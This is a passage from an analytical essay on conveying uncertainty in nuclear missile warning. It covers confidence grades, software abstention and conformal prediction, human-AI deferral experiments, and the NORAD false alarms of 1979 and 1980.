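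Analysts don't always separate likelihood from confidence. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses an official estimate, made "with high confidence" but without a likelihood, that Iran would be unable to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. In 2002, American agencies also had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant that the statement was 90% likely to be true, or that most analysts agreed it was about 60% likely. In missile warning, NORAD's "high confidence" can also describe agreement between sensors.

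Friedman and Zeckhauser think the rating is vague because it merges three separate attributes:

| Attribute | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | How much does the estimate depend on evidence about this case, and how much on earlier beliefs? |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far could sensible people disagree about the probability? |
| Responsiveness | How much could the estimate change if the leader waited? |

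How certain advisers are and how much more they could learn by waiting are separate questions. In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was a military facility. But they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme, so the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that he had only low confidence that there was one. The reactor was also years away from producing weapons-grade material, and there were good ways to keep studying it. Bush decided not to strike. In 2011, President Obama's advisers were less certain that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, and they disagreed more. But they had run out of ways to learn about the compound, and its occupants might leave if they waited. Obama ordered the raid.

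Responsiveness helps explain why the presidents chose differently, but the cases also differ in many other ways. For example, bombing another country's reactor is a bigger step than raiding a house.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with 223 officials at the US National War College. In one scenario, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The scenario also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether they expected further investigation to change their estimate. The probability, the level of disagreement and the expectation of change each had a clear effect on support for acting. The effect of the amount of evidence narrowly missed statistical significance.

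Responsiveness mattered most for whether officials wanted to wait. The table gives their average support for waiting, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree a lot | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree a little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Even when the estimate was unlikely to change, officials were more willing to wait if the analysts disagreed. Waiting may be sensible when there is time to find out why they disagree. In a missile conference, it could use up the remaining minutes without producing any new information. The officials read their scenarios without such a deadline, so the experiment can't show how they would behave with one.

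### When the decision is due in minutes

For a decision about timing, Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend describing responsiveness directly. In one of their examples, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. They expect that within a month there is a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't and a 50% chance of learning nothing decisive. The possible future estimates have to average out to today's:

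$$0.35\times 1+0.15\times 0+0.5\times 0.7=0.7$$

If they don't, the analysts have made a mistake. Someone who expects the estimate to rise should raise it now.

The same approach works over minutes. In the earlier crisis example, a radar report due in three minutes would either make an attack almost certain or lower its probability from 90% to about a third. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the radar has about an 86% chance of confirming the alarm. An officer could say, "The probability of an attack is about 90%. Radar reports in three minutes and will probably confirm it, but if it doesn't, we drop to about one in three." That takes around ten seconds to say and is more useful than "moderate confidence" for deciding whether to wait.

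Staff could prepare much of this in advance, since they know roughly when each radar should detect a missile and may have estimates of the radar's error rates. The result still depends on how independent the sensors are. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms would also affect the radar, agreement between the two would raise the probability only to about 98.9%, just short of a 99% threshold for justifying a launch.

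Low analytic confidence is no reason to wait if new information would arrive too late to use. For example, radar may detect a submarine-launched missile too late for a launch order, so a president who wants to launch before impact has to decide on the current estimate.

Low confidence could still be a reason not to launch at all. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without solid evidence, even when the probability is high. This objection seems especially strong when the harm would come from a nuclear strike. It is also a reason to tell the president how reliable the evidence is, even when there is no time to improve it.

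The time available for a decision also depends on policy. A president prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate with the surviving forces can wait to see whether the missiles explode, which is the most conclusive evidence. Under a policy of launch on warning, the president would have to decide without that evidence.

### Graphical formats

Some agencies are also looking at ways to show uncertainty on maps and charts. Viewers can take in a picture quickly, and they don't need to know English or be good with numbers to understand shading. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested visual and written formats with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants used network charts to judge how likely each of 12 people was to belong to an insurgent group. The lines showed probability by their darkness, by their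 thickness or with a written term.

Participants distinguished between probabilities better with words than with line thickness, and words also led to more consistent answers when participants saw the same probability twice. Line darkness did about as well as words. In all three formats, estimates for the same line or term varied widely between participants.

The researchers left out a key to see how people would naturally interpret the shading, so a chart that explained its shading might do better. But people can tell only a limited number of greys apart, so shading is no better than words at distinguishing very small probabilities. A president listening by telephone also wouldn't see the chart.

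## Systems that decline to give an assessment

When its uncertainty is too great, software can withhold its answer and leave the case to people, instead of giving an answer with the uncertainty shown in words, numbers or shading. This is called abstention. Ruggieri and Pugnana's *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* distinguishes it from two related designs, in which a model passes hard cases to another model or to a human expert chosen because they are likely to do better.

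### When to decline

The software scores each category as usual, then computes a measure of its uncertainty. The simplest measure is the highest score. If that score is above a threshold set in advance, the software reports the category that received it. Otherwise, it reports that it can't classify the event, and an officer has to take over.

Chow's rule, published in 1970, gives the best threshold when the probabilities are accurate. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the most probable category has probability $p_{\max}$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$, so the software should decline when:

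$$p_{\max}\le 1-c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and $c=0.2$. With these settings, software assessing a hot spot would answer "launch" if the probability of a launch were above 80%, answer "not a launch" if it were below 20%, and decline in between. The software doesn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%, because the answer is the same. But estimates near either threshold have to be right, and overconfident software will answer when it should decline. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

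In missile warning the two possible errors also have very different costs. A more general version of the rule, in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of declining. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, $C_f$ the cost of wrongly reporting one and $C_m$ the cost of missing one, the software should decline when:

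$$\frac{c}{C_m}\le p\le 1-\frac{c}{C_f}$$

With illustrative penalties of 1 for declining, 100 for a false report and 10,000 for a missed attack, the software declines whenever the probability of attack is between 0.01% and 99%. That range includes both alarms in the earlier example, the one during a calm period (0.1%) and the one during a crisis (90%). Software that follows the rule would therefore decline to assess most of the alarms that a leader might need help with.

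The penalty for declining also depends on what people can still do with the case. If they have no time to check anything, $c$ might be 50, and the range shrinks to between 0.5% and 50%. The software would then answer "no attack" to the calm alarm and "attack" to the crisis alarm. Under this rule, the software guesses more often as the deadline approaches, and a leader who hears the answer may not know it was a guess.

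### Fewer errors, more unanswered cases

Two figures describe how a system that abstains is performing. Coverage is the share of events that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In an invented example, software classifies 100 hot spots as launches or harmless:

| Threshold for answering | Answered (coverage) | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
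| None | 100 (100%) | 11 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 80 (80%) | 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 50 (50%) | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Someone has to choose the balance between the error rate and coverage, the share of cases the system assesses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to do this: follow Chow and assign a penalty to declining, set a target error rate, or set a target coverage. If a vendor advertises a 2% error rate without the coverage, decision-makers can't tell how often the system declines to give an assessment.

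Selective risk also averages errors together, even though some matter much more than others. Suppose ten of the 100 hot spots are launches, but only two of those launches are among the 50 hot spots that the software classifies at the highest threshold. If its one error is a missed launch, it has missed half of the launches it classified. It leaves the other eight launches for people to assess.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar result for stomach and bowel images. When the software answered only the quarter of images it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, mainly because it wrongly flagged fewer normal images. It still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and experts had to do most of the remaining work of finding abnormalities.

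A system can abstain mostly on cases it would get wrong and still leave most of its errors in place. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, software declined to classify only 18 of 1,000 scans, 12 of which it would have got wrong. This cut the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%, but 22 of the original 34 errors remained among the answers it gave.

### Lists of possible explanations

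Software that can't identify a single cause may still be able to rule some out. A prediction set is a list of possible causes built to contain the true one at a stated rate, often using conformal prediction. For example, developers might want a list drawn from "space launch", "missile test", "attack" and "sensor fault" to contain the true cause 90% of the time.

They start with past events whose causes they know, say 99 of them, which the software didn't train on. For each event, they subtract the score that the software gave to the true cause from 1, so a high result means the software did badly. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(99+1)\times 0.9=90$. If it is 0.85, the software will list every label with a score of at least 0.15 for a new event:

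| Label | Score for the new event | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Space launch | 0.50 | Yes |
| Missile test | 0.28 | Yes |
| Sensor fault | 0.17 | Yes |
| Attack | 0.05 | No |

A clear event may get a list with only one label, and a puzzling one may get all four, which amounts to abstention. Averaged over many events, at least 90% of the lists are guaranteed to contain the true cause. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) explains that this guarantee doesn't require the model to be good or its scores to be calibrated. A bad model produces longer lists. The guarantee does require the old and new events to be exchangeable, which roughly means they could have arrived in any order.

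Dataset shift breaks that condition, and a first nuclear attack would be an extreme shift. None of the 99 past events was an attack, so the 90% does not measure how often the list would include "attack" during a real one. Software that never listed "attack" could have a perfect record until the first attack.

Developers can try to fix this by setting a separate threshold for each label, using only past events with that cause. By the same formula, a useful threshold for "attack" would need at least nine past attacks for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. With no past attacks, the only way to keep the guarantee is to put "attack" on every list, where it gives a leader no information. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which studies rare categories in collections of plant and wildlife photographs, could report accuracy by category only for categories with enough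 test images. Developers could use simulated attacks instead, but, as with calibration, the guarantee would then hold only for the simulation.

As with confidence intervals, people also misread the guarantee as a promise about the case in front of them. Suppose the software lists the true cause for 98% of 900 easy events and 68% of 100 hard ones. Its overall coverage is 95%, but an officer looking at a hard event should trust the list much less than that. Even specialists sometimes describe overall coverage as if it were the probability for a single case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says of one patient's prediction set that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability", and Cresswell and colleagues told participants that there was "a 92% probability" that the answer was on the list they were looking at.

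If a 90% list leaves out "attack", that does not imply that an attack is impossible or that there is a 10% chance of one, though a leader might draw either conclusion.

Lists did help people in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues. In its main part, 450 participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some got no help, some always saw the model's top three labels, and some saw conformal lists. The conformal group was more accurate than the top-three group on all three tasks. On the comments, for example, the conformal group scored 59.1% and the top-three group 55.4%. Lists with one label helped most. The lists did not consistently make people faster, and on objects that the model recognised badly, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

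These tasks had no deadline, and every label was equally common, whereas attacks are rare. No participant saw a single answer with a calibrated percentage, so the experiment can't show that a list is better than "5% chance of attack". A list also leaves out how likely each answer is, which a leader needs to know to make the decision. "Missile test or attack" looks the same whether the chance of an attack is 20% or 80%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says the value of these sets to decision-makers "remains elusive", because it's unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to people's goals.

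### What people do when the software declines

Several experiments have found that when a system declines to assess a case, people handle that case differently than they would if the system didn't exist. Developers often assume there is no such difference when they estimate the benefit of abstention.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model had deferred to human judgement on all 80. For each photograph, participants were told that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

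On average, people were less accurate when they saw the model's prediction. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is evidence against a display that reads "cannot assess, but probably an attack". However, the researchers doubt that the result will hold for every task or level of expertise.

The same experiment shows why handing a case to a person may achieve nothing. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.80 left 20 hot spots to people, and the software would have misclassified seven of them. Officers with the success rates from the Serengeti study would misclassify about eight. Abstention helps only if people know something the software doesn't,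 or can find it out. The participants had the same photograph as the model, whereas a warning officer may be able to call the radar site.

A medical study found a more worrying effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, each with its own treatment. The clinicians first worked without AI. Half then saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other half, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the predictions that the system was set to withhold:

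| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians missed more of the conditions that needed treatment than they did without any AI. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the missing one. The share of conditions missed rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

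This is probably the closest evidence for missile warning, because a warning display could show confident labels for some objects and nothing for others. But the clinicians had no deadline, and they missed about a third of the needed treatments even without AI, so their task was much harder than most of what a warning centre handles.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I stay or should I show?* that a system should show information only when doing so is expected to reduce the human's errors. By this standard, the best time to withhold an answer isn't always when the software is least certain. In their two user studies, a policy trained to do this matched or beat letting people choose when to see the information, depending on the task. Training such a policy requires records of how people decide with and without the software's help, and nobody has such records for a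 nuclear attack.

### How a missing assessment looks in a nuclear crisis

A leader may take the system's silence as reassurance, as the clinicians seem to have done. That would be especially dangerous because well-designed software should be most likely to abstain on events unlike anything in its training data, and a real attack would be one of them.

A leader could also take the software's abstention as a sign that someone has attacked the sensors. By Blair's account, NORAD was once prepared to interpret outages this way. Bayes' rule shows when this would be reasonable. Suppose the software abstains in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary hours, but in half of the hours with an attack, because of jamming or unfamiliar missiles. An abstention is then 500 times as likely during an attack as in an ordinary hour. In the calm period, with a base rate of 1 in 10 million, the probability of an attack after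 an abstention is only 0.005%. In the crisis, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 33%.

If the software abstained in one ordinary hour in ten, the crisis figure would be only 0.5%. The meaning of "cannot assess" therefore depends on how often the system abstains when nothing is wrong, and the leader's staff need to know that rate. They also need to know why the system abstained, because a blinded satellite and an unfamiliar research rocket can both cause abstention but are very different evidence about an attack.

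An adversary could try to make the system abstain. This would probably be easier than making it report something false, because the adversary only has to lower its confidence. Light jamming or a few odd-looking launches might be enough. Repeated abstentions could teach officers to ignore them before a real attack, or keep officers busy during one. The tactic is also risky for the adversary, because the other side might take an abstention as a sign that an attack has begun.

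Even without an adversary, abstention leaves the hardest cases to officers who have little time to assess them. In Marsh's timeline, a submarine-launched missile left only a few minutes after radar detection. If the software uses part of that time before abstaining, officers have to start their own assessment with less. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time. Late abstention would have the opposite effect. One remedy is to require the software to abstain if it has not reached an assessment by a fixed time, such as ten seconds after the first detection.

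*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists meaningful human control over nuclear decisions among its principles for using AI. Handing a case to an officer who can't investigate it doesn't seem to meet that standard, even though a person is formally in charge.

*Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that deferral can also give people long runs of cases with the same right answer. Students who notice such a run in a multiple-choice exam sometimes abandon correct answers because they expect more variety. Nearly every event that warning software defers will be harmless, so an officer who has dismissed thirty in a row might doubt that the next is harmless simply because the run has been so long.

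Abstention also doesn't protect against confident mistakes. The European Leadership Network describes a fictional war in which American warning software, trained on synthetic data and with a perfect record on test launches, reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles that doesn't exist. The operator has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. A threshold for abstention would make no difference if the software's confidence score for the false barrage was high.

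### "Cannot assess" or a forced guess

Despite these problems, an explicit "cannot assess" may be safer than making the software guess, because a guess can stop people from noticing that they don't know the answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would on a warning display, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones raised the rate only from 1% to 7%.

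People also became more confident as they became less accurate. In the second study, without payments, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Film trivia is very different from missile warning, and officers have training and procedures that the participants lacked. The AI never abstained, so the experiments show that bad guesses do harm but don't test whether replacing them with "cannot assess" would help.

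In the results from Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when they saw the mostly wrong predictions (41%) as when the AI deferred (42%), but they gave far more unneeded treatments when they saw the predictions. In missile warning, the equivalent benefit of deferring would be fewer false reports of attack without more missed attacks. The comparison overstates the benefit of abstention, though, because about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Real software can't identify which of its answers are wrong. In the example with 100 hot spots, 13 of the 20 answers withheld at a threshold of 0.80 would have been right.

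Occasional abstention may also affect how people treat the answers they get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, when everyone got advice, people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention, but the difference could be due to chance.

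Senior officers presumably resemble the self-rated experts, so abstention might keep them from ignoring the software. But all the advice in that experiment was sound. If the software later reported a false attack with high confidence, officers who had become more receptive to its advice would be worse off.

When its software declines to give an assessment, the warning command can still give one. The president needs the best available probability, even a rough one, because doing nothing is also a decision. An officer might say, "The software can't classify this object. It does this about once a week, usually for new rockets. We put the chance of an attack at under 1%, and we'll have radar data in three minutes." This gives the president much less reason than a blank screen would to assume either that all is well or that the sensors are under attack.

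## How confidence levels are passed up the chain and tied to military actions

The officers who study an alarm would probably not brief the president themselves. Their assessment goes through a warning centre, a commander and perhaps a White House aide, and each of them may shorten it. Military rules can tie actions such as starting bomber engines to the confidence level a commander reports, so forces may act on a one-word report before the president has heard anything.

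### How doubts drop out of a message

Take the invented alert from the North Pacific, a single plume that software scored at 0.97 as a launch and analysts gave a 5% chance of being an attack. It might go up the chain like this:

| Speaker | What the speaker knows | What the speaker passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite operator | The score is 0.97, but the developers trained the software on few rockets of this type | "Valid missile launch" |
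| Warning centre | A radar has found a matching object, but its track is still rough | "Two sensors confirm a launch" |
| NORAD's commander | A foreign navy may have planned a test tonight | "High confidence" |
| White House aide | NORAD has reported high confidence | "NORAD is confident this is an attack" |

Only the aide says something false, by treating trust in the sensors as confidence that an attack is under way. But that mistake is easy to make once the caveats are gone, and the president can't tell from the last message what they were, or even that anyone had doubts.

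The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and then passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. Some of this is unavoidable, since a president can't review satellite readings in ten minutes. But it gives whoever writes the summary a lot of influence over the decision.

Caveats can be lost as a report is passed up the chain, even when people have days to write. After the false alarm of November 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter a detailed report. He thought the warning system was fundamentally sound, but wrote that the incident "causes me real concern" and that considerable work remained. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed the report to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a covering note for the president. According to the note,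 Brown had concluded that the system "has been vindicated".

That summary fairly states Brown's main point but leaves out his concern. Carter could still find the concern in the attached report, which Odom thought he should have a chance to read "if only for the record", but a president on a conference call has no attached report to check.

### NORAD's confidence grades

Public documents name some of NORAD's confidence levels but don't define them. Marsh described "high" and "low" confidence, and NORAD reported "no confidence" in one of the alarms of June 1980. A NORAD paper from July 1980 probably also refers to "medium". These terms suggest a four-step scale of none, low, medium and high, although NORAD may have changed its scale between documents.

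NORAD also passed on its own confidence or assessment, alongside its "system confidence". A memorandum in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two tests that went wrong that March. In the first, a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. NORAD held a missile display conference each time and gave both judgements, but censors have removed the values.

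The second judgement is presumably about whether North America is under attack. Hayes quotes Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on events that commanders have "assessed as YES", which suggests a yes-or-no answer. When Soviet submarines fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, NORAD could have had high confidence in its sensors and still answered no. Anyone who relays only one of the two judgements should say which one it is.

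Strategic Command does define some of its other grades. In the 2011 instruction, sensor coverage is graded red if a type of sensor covers less than 25% of the threat area, yellow from 25% to 74.9%, and green at 75% or more.

### November 1979

When a test scenario reached NORAD's live displays on 9 November 1979, they showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. According to Brown's report, which Odom forwarded, NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. A senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference.

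Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, noticed that something was wrong. Data they received directly from some of the sensors showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, so nobody brought in the president.

NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off anyway, though the president was not on board.

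Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and addressed this point directly, so his account seems more reliable.

In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again and said other warning systems showed no launches.

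If that is what happened, the first two calls gave Brzezinski a missile count without NORAD's doubts about it. But sources disagree about the date. The Archive placed the story in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom's own notes, released in 2020, also raise questions about whether the call took place.

### June 1980

The June 1980 alarms were caused by a fault in equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for other command posts. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the equipment began replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

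The fullest account of the alarms is the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. Early on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no launches, but within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would be easy to destroy.

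The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board. Six minutes after the first false report, the display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display began to show an attack too, including 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference. He ended the second conference 32 minutes after the alarm began, once NORAD had said there was no attack.

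By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. The duty officer had convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures tied the launch of its airborne command post to that kind of conference, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The president's emergency command aircraft had also taxied into position, but a watch officer held it there, according to a White House fact sheet at the National Security Archive.

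When the false data returned on the afternoon of 6 June, SAC again ordered its crews to start engines. Two minutes after the first false display, the command posts held a missile display conference, and NORAD immediately reported "no confidence" in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) adds that the president's aircraft did not move this time.

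| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attack on NORAD's own display | Yes | No | No |
| Highest conference | Threat assessment | Threat assessment | Missile display |
| Aircraft that took off | Ten fighters, the president's command aircraft | Pacific Command's command aircraft | None |
| SAC bomber crews | No added alert, according to Brown | Started engines | Started engines |
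| End of the alarm | Judged false in under 6 minutes | SAC alert ended after 33 minutes | SAC alert ended after 17 minutes |

NORAD's clear statement of "no confidence" probably helped contain the third alarm, but officers had also seen the same fault three days earlier, and the command posts had since opened a permanent voice line to override false computer data.

In all three cases, officers resolved the alarm by checking evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Hart and Goldwater also mention that the missile counts in June did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce. As with the moonrise alarm of 1960, officers could not have made these checks if they had received only the system's conclusion.

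The explanation of the June alarms also lost a caveat. In mid-June, an assistant secretary of defence told Brown that a particular chip was the most likely cause, but investigators weren't certain. A few days later he briefed the press on the failure of a 46-cent chip. When Brown reported in July that NORAD hadn't been able to make the chip fail again, a surprised Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Later tests indicated that the chip was at fault, so the assistant secretary probably gave the press the right explanation, but with more certainty than the investigators had at the time.

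### Waiting for a grade before moving bombers

Until June 1980, SAC's forces could move before anyone had assessed a warning. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that during the Kuril launches that March, SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the threat assessment conference began.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, defended this practice to Carter on 13 June. SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Brown wrote that because all the bombers now waited on the ground, their alert status had to rise on any warning, "however unlikely" it later turned out to be.

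The rule seems to have changed within weeks. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper from 21 July, lists a new condition. SAC would not "posture" (raise the readiness of its forces) until it received either a certain grade of system confidence from NORAD or data directly from the sensors.

The scan is poor, and the machine transcription gives the required grade as "M23 or BI", most likely a misreading of "MED or HI" (medium or high). That reading fits the context and the number of characters, but it is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence about which grades counted. The evidence for the general change is stronger. According to Hart and Goldwater, by October SAC's duty officer had orders to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data under most conditions, instead of alerting the bombers on any indication of attack.

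The second route in the new rule allowed direct sensor data to get the bomber crews moving even if NORAD's computers or staff missed an attack. A rule based only on NORAD's grade would have made that grade a single point of failure.

### What happens when a grade triggers an action

When military actions are tied to confidence grades, a small change in the evidence can abruptly change what people do. Suppose "medium" confidence begins at a 50% chance that the warning is real, and a "medium" report sends hundreds of crew members to their aircraft. If two commanders look at the same data and one puts the chance at 48% and the other at 52%, only the second commander's report sends the crews.

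A single boundary also can't suit every action. In the earlier examples of the action threshold, a bomber take-off was worthwhile above about a 0.05% chance of attack, and a missile launch only above 99%. A 50% boundary would be far too high for the bombers and far too low for the missiles.

System confidence is also an awkward trigger because it doesn't measure the probability of an attack. If two sensors clearly detect a single test missile, crews could be sent to their bombers even though almost nobody thinks an attack is under way.

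Commanders may also choose a confidence level based on the actions it will trigger. An officer who is unsure but wants bomber crews ready could report "medium" as a precaution. Another might report "low" because the Soviet Union could notice the bombers' preparations and respond. In 1980, reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a chain reaction of this kind, and a defence official wouldn't rule it out.

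Either habit makes the grade less informative to a president. Suppose a commander reports "medium" in half of real attacks and in 1 of every 200 false alarms. A "medium" report then multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, which would raise a 1% probability to about 50%. If the commander starts reporting "medium" in 1 of every 20 false alarms, to get the crews moving, the report multiplies the odds by only 10 and raises the probability to about 9%. A president who didn't know about the habit would badly overestimate the danger.

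Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who assess an attack separate from the people who respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, although Hart and Goldwater found little or no formal study of the question. But tying SAC's actions to NORAD's grade partly undoes this separation, because the assessors then know that the grade they choose will move forces.

The label given to a missile event still triggered actions in 2011. The instruction that Hayes examined stresses classifying these events correctly because the classification "prompts certain actions". In the system that warns regional forces, failing to report a qualifying missile is a "mission failure", while reporting one that never existed is a "false report" that the operator must cancel. Those terms seem likely to push an uncertain operator towards reporting.

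Software could end up triggering military actions without anyone clearly deciding that it should. Staff might first display a model score beside the commander's confidence grade, then define "medium" as a score above 0.5 to save time. After that, a score of 0.51 could start the engines before an officer had checked the sensors. In its 2026 solicitation for space-threat software, the Pentagon already asks for confidence-scored alerts in automated workflows, although the solicitation doesn't mention nuclear forces.

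A well-calibrated score wouldn't have prevented the alarms of June 1980 either. NORAD's computers had correctly found no missiles, but other equipment introduced an error when it prepared the messages. The same kind of fault could change a score of 0.00 to 0.22 after the software had computed it.

### Why commanders want fixed rules

Despite these problems, fixed rules have large advantages when there are only minutes to act. Officers can agree in advance on which risks are worth taking, while they are calm and have time to argue. Staff at each post know what the others will do, and investigators can later check whether people followed the rule. A junior officer also doesn't have to persuade a general that the bombers should start their engines.

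After the first alarm, in 1979, Brown told Carter that officials were clarifying the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft. No fighters took off in June 1980, possibly in part because procedures had improved.

Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. Officers had handled the false data well, but the senators worried that the same officers might not have recognised a real attack that began during the "air of confusion" afterwards. A rule requiring officers to dismiss reports after a known fault could be dangerous in that situation.

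Automatic triggers are easiest to justify for low-effort steps that people can reverse, such as sending crews to their aircraft. The case for them weakens as actions become harder to undo or more alarming to an adversary. When a grade triggers an action, the commander can give the reason along with the grade: "No confidence. All sensors are working and none shows a launch." This takes a few seconds longer than giving the grade alone, but it lets the listener notice if one of those facts is wrong.

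### The demand for "unambiguous" warning

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction repeatedly requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". A leader who can't tell what a warning means may waste the time available or act on a misunderstanding, but the evidence itself may be ambiguous when the leader has to decide. Hayes notes that the instruction requires some parts of the system to keep working throughout a war, with performance that declines as conditions become more hostile. The instruction still requires those parts to supply unambiguous information.

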